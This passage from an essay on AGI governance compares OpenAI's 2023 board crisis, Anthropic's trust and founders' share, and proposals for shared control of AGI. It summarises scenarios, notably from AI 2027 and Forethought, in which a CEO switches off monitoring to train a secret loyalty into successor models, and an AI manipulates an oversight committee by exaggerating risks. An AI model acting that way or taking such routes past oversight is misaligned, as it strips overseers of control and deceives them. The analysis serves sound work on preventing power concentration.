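On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In their public statement, they said only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them. Brockman quit the same day. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and told Microsoft minutes before they told the public.

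### The staff's threat to leave

Nobody outside the board had the legal power to reverse its decision. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Murati tried to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. The company was also ready to hire OpenAI employees who followed them.

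More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much more believable because employees who left would still have jobs. An employee who resigned alone might have achieved nothing, but the letter showed everyone how many others had signed. Unlike the allies in Boix and Svolik's model, OpenAI's staff hardly had to guess whether others would join their rebellion. Press reports later suggested that many of them did not want to work at Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could have tested it only by risking losing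 almost all their staff.

They reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

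OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board and could only threaten to leave, whereas the Central Committee that saved Khrushchev in 1957 had formal authority over the Presidium.

### Why the board failed

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require dismissal. It also found that they had acted hastily and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

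Toner gave a different account in a 2024 interview. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She thought they had to keep their plan to remove him secret because he would have done everything he could to stop it. If she is right, they could not have given the warning that WilmerHale thought they should have.

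Toner's argument explains why the directors acted without warning, but not why they gave the staff almost no evidence after the vote, when they no longer needed secrecy. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who by then supported Altman's return. Many employees saw a popular chief executive dismissed without a reason, and their letter accused the directors of incompetence.

Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The share sale supports their argument, but loyalty to Altman and anger at the directors' silence would also have pushed employees to side with him. A better explanation from the board might have kept some of the staff on its side, but Microsoft could still have hired the rest.

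### OpenAI's later structure

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business but dropped the plan in May 2025, after former employees and others objected and the company held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, OpenAI restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent.

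The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The people who could remove the company's directors were therefore mostly the directors themselves. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board.

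The one exception in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures and can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. However, the committee's members come from the Foundation's board, so a majority of that board could presumably replace them.

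### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, in 2021. In 2023 the company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would gradually gain the power to elect most of its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics.

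Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), that majority is four of the seven, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

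The trust has five seats, and the trustees fill them by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, so a majority could presumably drop a colleague within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four trustees were in office in October: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and the list of trustees supports that view.

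### The founders' share

Before its IPO, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give seven co-founders joint voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders now own a company that holds a single share in Anthropic. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything except the trust's four board seats, and the ordinary shares carry the rest. This lets the founders choose who fills the other three seats, and issuing more stock cannot dilute their vote.

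The arrangement almost completely separates control from ownership. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2 percent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but giving it away will not reduce their say over the special share.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. Any four of the seven can therefore control it, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out. If they can't form a majority, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The majority is of the founders who remain, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so the number needed falls as founders leave:

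| Founders remaining | Founders needed to control the share |
| --- | --- |
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Fewer than 3 | The share ends after 90 days |

Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president of Anthropic and chairs its board, could eventually control a majority of the general vote. Both are among the seven founders, and they now need two others to agree with them. If only one other founder remained, they would need nobody else. The 90-day rule would end the founders' control before one person could hold it for long.

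Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies that give Amodei further votes of his own, from stock belonging to charities. These votes make no difference while the founders agree, since the founders' share is enough to win, but they could matter if the founders deadlocked or their share ended.

### Who can change the trust

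When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an early charter, found that amending the charter to change the trust's powers also required the approval of 75 percent of the board. If the trust had chosen three of five directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree. But the trust also had its own agreement, which was still secret.

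*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's charter in force just before the public offering gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, but assumes that the trust agreement must contain one. Days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed rules.

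Anthropic then published the trust agreement with its filing. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on certain matters, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

This gives Anthropic's staff a formal part in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's staff settled by threatening to leave. If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could not vote them out, but they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The employees' vote protects the trust only if they are willing to refuse such a request. The company's managers also hire and dismiss staff, so they have some influence over who can vote, though much less than Stalin had over his party's delegates.

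### Comparing the two companies

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | The Foundation's directors appoint the company's board and their own successors | The trustees choose four of seven company directors and their own successors, and the founders' share decides the other three |
| Dismissal | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Foundation can replace that board | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can replace four of its members |
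| Vacancies | Three unfilled seats let four directors dismiss Altman in 2023 | An unfilled trust seat left the board split three to three in early October 2026 |
| Staff | They have no vote, but their threat to leave reversed the 2023 dismissal | They vote on limited matters and can also leave |

Neither chief executive can fill the board alone. Altman has one vote among the Foundation's directors, and Amodei has one vote among the founders. Anthropic separates the people who appoint directors from the directors more clearly than OpenAI does, since most of the Foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board. But the trust has a majority only if the trustees fill all the seats they control. According to loops, the trust had appointed three of Anthropic's six directors in early October, and the chief executive could break a tie. By leaving one seat empty, the trust had given up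 its majority, and Amodei could win any vote in which the other two directors not appointed by the trust supported him.

Staff who can leave are an uncertain safeguard against one-person rule. They can refuse to work for a chief executive they distrust, but at OpenAI staff used the same power to defeat the directors who were supposed to oversee the chief executive. This power depends on the company needing its staff, so it would weaken if AI replaced most of them.

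These companies also operate under laws that their leaders cannot rewrite alone. A director who loses a vote can go to court, investors can sue, and employees can join a rival, so losing a boardroom fight is far less dangerous than losing one in Stalin's Politburo. But outside pressure can instead help the chief executive against the body meant to restrain him, as it did in 2023, when investors and Microsoft helped Altman.

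Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to decide whether to use AGI, and neither requires several people to consent before it uses a powerful model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but a company can use a model internally without releasing it. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can replace directors who allow a dangerous use, but those directors would first have to find out about it and decide whether to stop it.

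## Which routes to one-person rule would be open in a body controlling AGI

No multi-key body controls AGI yet, so predictions about how one member might take over such a body rest on arguments, invented scenarios and comparisons with governments. Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes one of the fullest arguments in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems.

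### People who could refuse

Forethought argues that even dictators have historically needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people could refuse, but advanced AI could replace them.

The claim that a ruler needs many people's cooperation fits keeping power better than taking it. Eleven officers were enough to arrest Beria in 1953, and Forethought accepts that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. But Pinochet could not annul the 1988 plebiscite after the police and his fellow commanders refused to help. Refusal was a much weaker check on Stalin, whose officials feared him and one another. The argument still holds if the check was weak, as long as AI could remove it.

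One of the three risk factors in Forethought's report is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people will want AI systems to obey the law. But laws and orders can conflict, and somebody has to decide beforehand which the system will follow. In one of the report's examples, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority, so the robots obey illegal orders in some situations.

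Another route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent system unnoticed, because this took a great deal of technical work. But if AI systems do a company's research, its chief executive could have them do this work too. The systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, and a later generation might run military equipment.

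The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Once AI does the research, fewer of their own employees will need access. An executive could cite productivity to demand unmonitored use, and a head of state could cite national security.

In a multi-key body, a keyholder with exclusive access to the AI can act without asking the others. If the AI has a secret loyalty, keyholders may freely approve the use of a system that serves somebody else. And if one keyholder commands a loyal AI workforce, the others can vote no but will have nobody to enforce the vote.

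### A committee of executives and officials

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, gives a fairly detailed description of such a body. In its "slowdown" ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and fears that the company's AI has goals nobody intended. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of five rivals. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the project.

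The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The committee's orders outrank those of individual project leaders. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against a colleague.

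These rules leave a large gap. The AI sets out the options for dealing with China, and the President chooses one after consulting the committee. On that question, the other members have roughly the same advisory role as Bonaparte's fellow consuls had.

The committee restrains the President better during the 2028 election. Several of his allies sit on it and few members support the opposition, but enough members vote to give both candidates much the same help from the AI, partly because of the threat that somebody would tell the public about unequal treatment.

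An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement couldn't last and that the committee would eventually have to surrender its power to democratic institutions or use AI to subvert them, possibly after purging some of its own members. If the members split, neither side would have the AI to itself, and Congress could influence the outcome. Forethought sees a related danger in training powerful AI to defer completely to any committee. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed all the powers of government, but such an AI would obey a committee that did the same, so the committee could stage a coup. Its members might then turn on one another, as the Roman triumvirs did.

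*AI 2027* presents all of this as a forecast, not a recommendation. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which helps in finding plausible moves but can't show how often those moves would work. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the group's single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The same group, the AI Futures Project, set out its recommendation in *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

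### A chief executive who takes over quietly

The group had already published a darker variation, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The story runs as follows:

1. In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He discusses this with a version of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs.
2. He collects administrative permissions. Under cover of an investigation into spies, he gets a few submissive employees to grant him the rest.
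3. With the monitoring switched off, copies of the AI train a secret loyalty to him into the next model, which later passes it on to its own successor.
4. The President sets up an oversight committee that decides by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. Some members think about seizing more power, but the AI exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it.
5. The committee, under the AI's influence, lobbies the government to merge all American AGI projects. Rival executives have their own AIs test OpenBrain's for hidden loyalties, and the tests find nothing.
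6. An ally wins the presidency and makes the chief executive a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people and rules from behind the President.

The committee's voting rules hardly matter in this story, because the decisive step comes before the committee exists.

The team's guesses of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent. These figures apply only if AI systems don't seize control for themselves. Somebody who put the chance of such an AI takeover at 50 percent would have to halve the guesses, to between 1 and 10 percent overall. The guesses would be higher if they included takeovers by a small group. They are personal judgments, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

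The story also assumes several things that the estimate is not conditional on. In it, developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but nobody can reliably check what its goals are. One company is well ahead of the rest, and its chief executive wants power. AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since people who can't check an AI's goals will find it hard to know whether their training worked.

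The story is also weak on persuasion, because it requires experienced politicians and executives who distrust one another to keep taking the AI's advice without noticing whom it favors. An AI far better at politics than any human might manage that, but the story assumes this ability without giving evidence for it. AI Futures Project also thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover.

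### Seats and keys

Control of appointments would work much as it did in governments. If the committee in *AI 2027* had ten officials, all the President's subordinates, and five executives, the President would control 10 of the 15 votes. With five of each, he would need one executive's vote for a majority. Any executive could still block a change to the Spec, but not a decision that needed only a majority.

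Control over training the next model would be a new and stronger form of the power to appoint officials. The appendix on power grabs in *AI 2027* compares it to changing an institution's hiring process to favor loyalists, except that AI could be more consistently loyal than any person. A leader who controlled the training of one model could put copies of it in every post at once, whereas Stalin's staff had to place officials one at a time, and some of them, like Uglanov, later turned against him.

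Revoking a member's security clearance might be enough to sideline them without an arrest. AI Futures Project cites as a precedent Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He lost his clearance after the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose its nuclear policy. A keyholder without a clearance might keep their vote but lose the right to see the logs or the test results.

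Cryptographic keys would change how members are expelled. Under a scheme like Shamir's, declaring a seat vacant doesn't take away the keyholder's piece of the secret. But any group large enough to meet the threshold can recover the secret, divide it again and leave the others out. In a four-of-seven body, four members could expel three this way.

Vacancies would be less useful to an ambitious member, because the number of key pieces a cryptographic threshold requires doesn't fall when members leave. American commissions have reinterpreted their quorum rules so that one member could act alone, but three members with one piece each can't use a key that requires four. The members would probably want a backup in case too many pieces were lost, and whoever held it could act without the others.

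### Emergencies and succession

Emergency powers would remain a route to one-person rule, almost unchanged. Forethought expects that a war, a pandemic or political instability could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly and with little oversight. In both OpenBrain scenarios, competition with China is the reason for concentrating the country's computing power in one project.

Part of this has already happened. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim criticizes the White House for deciding on its own who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, possibly the first such decision a government has had to make. No collective body had authority over the question, so none was taken over, but an executive can acquire a power this way before anyone has made rules for sharing it.

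*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends response plans for several crises, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and internal power grabs. These plans could conflict. If the plan for theft lets one person take full control as soon as anyone reports a theft, a false report would be a good way to start a power grab.

Succession matters because some keyholders would be elected officials, whose keys pass to whoever wins the next election. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide how much its AI may help the candidates for one of the committee's seats. In the past, a ruler's death also gave colleagues a chance to recover power, as after Stalin and Mao. Forethought suggests that a ruler could use AI to pursue the same goals indefinitely. That is more speculative than the rest of the comparison, but it would mean that personal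 rule no longer ended with the ruler's death, which has been its most dependable end.

### Computing power, weights and administrators

In a body controlling AGI, control of the machines would be the equivalent of commanding troops. Anyone with the system's weights and enough computing power can run it, whatever the keyholders have decided. The machines' administrators would be in much the same position as the Kremlin guards who answered to Beria in 1953. A would-be ruler might need fewer people than Beria did, since the chief executive in the OpenBrain story needs only a handful of compliant employees.

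A model's weights are also easier to steal unnoticed than an army. Lepidus could see his soldiers leaving, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Running many copies still takes data centers, which are expensive and hard to hide, so a stolen copy is much more useful to a company or a state than to one person acting alone.

Splitting a key among several people protects the weights only while the pieces are apart. With basic secret sharing, somebody has to reassemble the key on a computer before the model can run, and an administrator of that computer could copy the key.

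Separate AI projects might restrain one another as Chile's separate armed services did. Forethought argues that several projects of similar strength could monitor each other's systems, while a single project would be a single point of failure for every ministry and military unit that relied on it. Forethought also accepts that centralization could reduce the pressure to race and make theft harder. If armies come to depend on AI weapons, whoever controls the weights will also control the armed forces.

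### One adviser for every keyholder

Control of information could become a much stronger route than it has been. According to Forethought, coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. If all of a country's officers took advice from the same AI, whoever controlled it could use it to urge them all at once to support a coup. Keyholders who shared an AI adviser would be equally vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

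Simple arithmetic shows how much protection they would lose. Suppose a harmful proposal comes before seven keyholders, each of whom has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, a higher threshold makes a mistake far less likely. If all seven follow one AI adviser that is wrong one time in ten, the threshold makes no difference:

| Approvals needed | Chance of approval, independent judgments | Chance of approval, one shared adviser |
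| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 7 | About 1 in 370 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 of 7 | About 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 of 7 | About 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

Real keyholders would fall somewhere between the two columns, because people who attend the same briefings are never fully independent. An adviser with a secret loyalty would be worse than the last column suggests, because it could choose when to give wrong advice.

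Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a more general reason why separate checks might fail together. If a central bank's published minutes are uninformative, legislators can question its governor, and if the answers are poor, politicians can replace the governor. But each of these checks depends on overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. Overseers who could not follow an AI's reasoning would be unable to understand its explanations, assess its answers or tell when to replace it.

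Rost's argument is about an AI that itself holds limited governing authority. Applying it to human keyholders is an inference, but it seems fair because Rost expects the same pattern wherever AI abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding them. Keyholders in that position could keep all their votes and still have no opinion of their own to express.

The argument is conceptual, and no experiment has tested it. Rost also separates reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning that no human mind could follow. Better tools would solve the first problem. Several AIs that checked one another might also change the result.

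### Where the comparison with governments breaks down

Keyholders would be better protected than members of past collective leaderships in two ways. Plotters have often profited from a colleague's absence, but they couldn't get an absent keyholder's piece of the key by threatening the people in the room. Anyone who needed five pieces would also have to reach five people, perhaps on different continents. Both protections follow from the mathematics, not from experience with any such body, and they help only if administrators can't bypass the lock.

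Foreign governments could also be keyholders, and no member could dismiss or arrest them. Forethought suggests sharing decisions among countries through agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent for Japan in July 1945. It gave up the veto in January 1948, when only the United States had bombs. A foreign keyholder's veto is likely to last only while it controls something the others need, such as data centers or the supply of chips.

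Speed would probably help an attacker. In June 1957 Khrushchev's supporters had three days to bring Central Committee members to Moscow. In *AI 2027*, nearly a million copies of a superintelligent AI work at 40 times human speed, so each could do 120 days' work in that time. The other keyholders could use the same AI to defend themselves if they still had access to it, so speed is most dangerous when only the attacker has access.

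A loyal AI workforce would also never change sides. Lepidus lost his army when his soldiers deserted, and OpenAI's directors gave way when the staff threatened to leave. Human accomplices would have reason to worry, since a ruler with such a workforce could replace them once they had served their purpose.

But if developers can make an AI obey a chief executive, they can very likely also make it obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, as the appendix to *AI 2027* points out. The chief executive also couldn't be sure of the AI's loyalty. AI Futures Project notes that an AI serving its master would look basically identical from the outside to one using that person for its own ends, and hopes that this will put some people off trying.

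## Rules and technical measures proposed to keep control of AGI shared

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) outlines a project in which several countries would build AGI together and none could take it over. The project is modeled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The paper is unfinished, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but it includes shares, thresholds and a draft treaty, so readers can work out who could outvote whom.

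The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips, so they could retaliate if the United States ignored them. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

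### Two ways to count two-thirds

Forethought proposes that each country's votes depend on how much of the project it owns. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23 percent would be offered to other buyers. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

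With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

The nine founders together own 67 percent, just over two-thirds. If the eight smaller ones divided their 15 percent equally and nobody outside the group supported a proposal, any one of them could block it. The result is very different if shares without votes drop out of the total:

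| Shares that count | US share of the total | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 52% | Another 14.7 percentage points |
| All except 23 percent owned by companies | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Nothing |

In the second case, the United States would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought more than one percentage point of the 23. If countries outside the founding group had no votes for their reserved 10 percent, they would have to buy more than 11 points to have the same effect.

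If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, only the rule requiring six founders' support would stop it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions, so a United States with 67.5 percent of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought presents the draft as a more detailed version of its plan, but only the treaty would bind governments.

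The original Intelsat had a voting rule that kept its largest member from making important decisions alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed other members' votes however large its own share was. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then pass such a decision even if the Europeans objected. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

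Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American voting share at 40 percent. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick and favorable start. Forethought's draft contains a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. That may be too late for the smaller founders, because once AGI exists, the United States may need their chips and money much less, and it would be giving up far more power than it did in Intelsat.

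### Switches and split keys

Voting rules can't stop a government from seizing the project's computers, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. Forethought therefore wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

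The kill switches may conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends cutting the data centers off from outside networks, which rules out a remote shutdown device. A foreign founder would then need a trusted officer inside the building, whom American soldiers could arrest. Forethought also doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one founder could, any of the nine could stop the project, or threaten to stop it to get something else.

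Shamir's secret sharing is an obvious way to divide control of the weights. The project could encrypt the enormous file with a short key and divide only the key. For example, suppose the key is 7, any two pieces should recover it, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The project picks the line y = 7 + 3x and hands out three points on it, (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

Two people holding the first two points can see that y goes from 10 to 2. This is a step of 3, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Going back one step from 10 gives the key, 7. Someone with only the point (1, 10) learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one line through that point. If the key were 4, for example, the step would be 6.

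To require six of nine pieces, the project would use a curve of degree five and a very large prime number in place of 11. The protection doesn't depend on a calculation being difficult, so even a superintelligent AI could not work out the key from five pieces. It might still find a flaw in the cipher that protects the weights, or trick a sixth founder into giving up their piece.

Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, even without the United States, which American negotiators would be unlikely to accept. The project could instead create two keys and require both. The United States would hold one, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five could recover it. Decryption would still require six founders, but the United States would have the same veto it already has in the voting.

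Secret sharing controls only the unlocking of the model. Once six founders have agreed to run it, whoever operates it can give it a task they never approved. The weights are also readable during training, before there is anything to divide, so the company that trains the model could keep a copy. In its earlier report on coups, Forethought suggested recording a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing it in several places. Anyone with access could later check whether somebody had altered the weights. But a copy would have the same fingerprint, so this would not reveal theft.

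### Two plans for an American project

Other plans assume that the US government runs the project alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the company Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including experts on nuclear command. Its discussion of who should control the AI is mostly a list of questions that designers will have to answer. How many people should independently approve a major decision, and which decisions are major? How would anyone notice that a member was acting under threat? How could the project remove a compromised member without creating a removal process that someone could take over?

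American nuclear command is only a partial model for sharing control of AGI. Its procedures make it hard for one officer to launch a weapon without orders, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so copying them would do little to restrain the person in charge. Harris and Harris also point out that the people who operate nuclear weapons have few choices beyond where to aim and whether to launch, while a user can ask an AI for almost anything. They therefore suggest that an AGI project would need some way to check the instructions people give its most dangerous models. Keyholders who approved a model's use without seeing those instructions would have little control over what it did.

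Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power over the project. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before and after its first stage of training, before the project used it internally, and before it received access to new systems or data. A simple majority could make less risky decisions that the board could later reverse.

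Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run briefly, but longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also halt training alone, and the board would decide whether to resume after a halt called by staff. This is a good answer to the complaint that shared control is too slow for emergencies, at least when stopping is the safe response.

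The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves strategic uses to other officials, partly to avoid giving the board too much power, and puts the concentration of power outside the scope of her plan. The board's approval of a model would not prevent the president from using it against domestic rivals. To prevent that, a multi-key body would also need to vote on what the model is used for.

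### A board with one member

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, as one model for choosing members. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats.

The U.S. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when it fell to two members, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It was the second loss in two years. GAO notes that a law for fiscal year 2020 had made matters worse by preventing most members from staying after their terms ended. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 18, 2025, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). The board still had one member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to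 Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). GAO warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice, the Spokesman-Review reported.

The law also requires the Energy Department to give the board access to its nuclear sites. But *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of very hazardous work or operational databases. So the board lost most of its influence, even though no one abolished it.

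The weapons sites kept operating because they did not need the board's approval. A multi-key body could instead require a fixed number of approvals for each use of AGI, so a leader would gain nothing by keeping seats empty. Anthropic's founders have a weaker arrangement, in which the number needed for control falls as founders leave. But with a fixed number, a boycott, or a Senate that refuses to confirm anyone, could stop the whole project. Each keyholder could reduce that risk by naming a replacement in advance.

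### Appointments and tenure

Staggered terms slow a takeover but don't prevent it, since a president who replaced one of five members with a loyalist each year would have a majority in the third year. If the president can also fire members, staggering adds no delay.

American law now makes it hard to protect board members from being fired. In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let President Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling probably means that Congress can no longer protect the members of any commission that exercises executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court has not fully defined that power, but a board that could halt a government AGI project would probably have some of it. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve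 governor, stay in office for now. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes that decision as narrow and reports a five-to-four vote. The majority relied partly on the country's tradition of independent central banking, and a new AGI board would have no such tradition to cite.

Congress can still set quorums and require supermajorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president's party usually has a bare majority on these commissions, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other party. A president could respond by firing every member from that party. But if the law required four votes on a five-seat commission, even when seats were empty, the three remaining members could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed a fourth. A fixed threshold and Senate confirmation could therefore partly replace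 protection from firing, as long as the Senate was willing to reject loyalists.

Shared control is better protected when separate authorities appoint the members, as Bogić Bogićević's refusal to vote for military action in Yugoslavia showed. Forethought's plan has this protection because each founding government would choose its own representative. To get six founders, an American president would need five foreign governments to agree. Milošević's method of taking over the appointing governments would be much harder to use against five foreign countries. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would depend on one president and one Senate, so the appointing power would be much less divided than in Switzerland, where no president nominates anyone.

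### Emergencies, advice and audits

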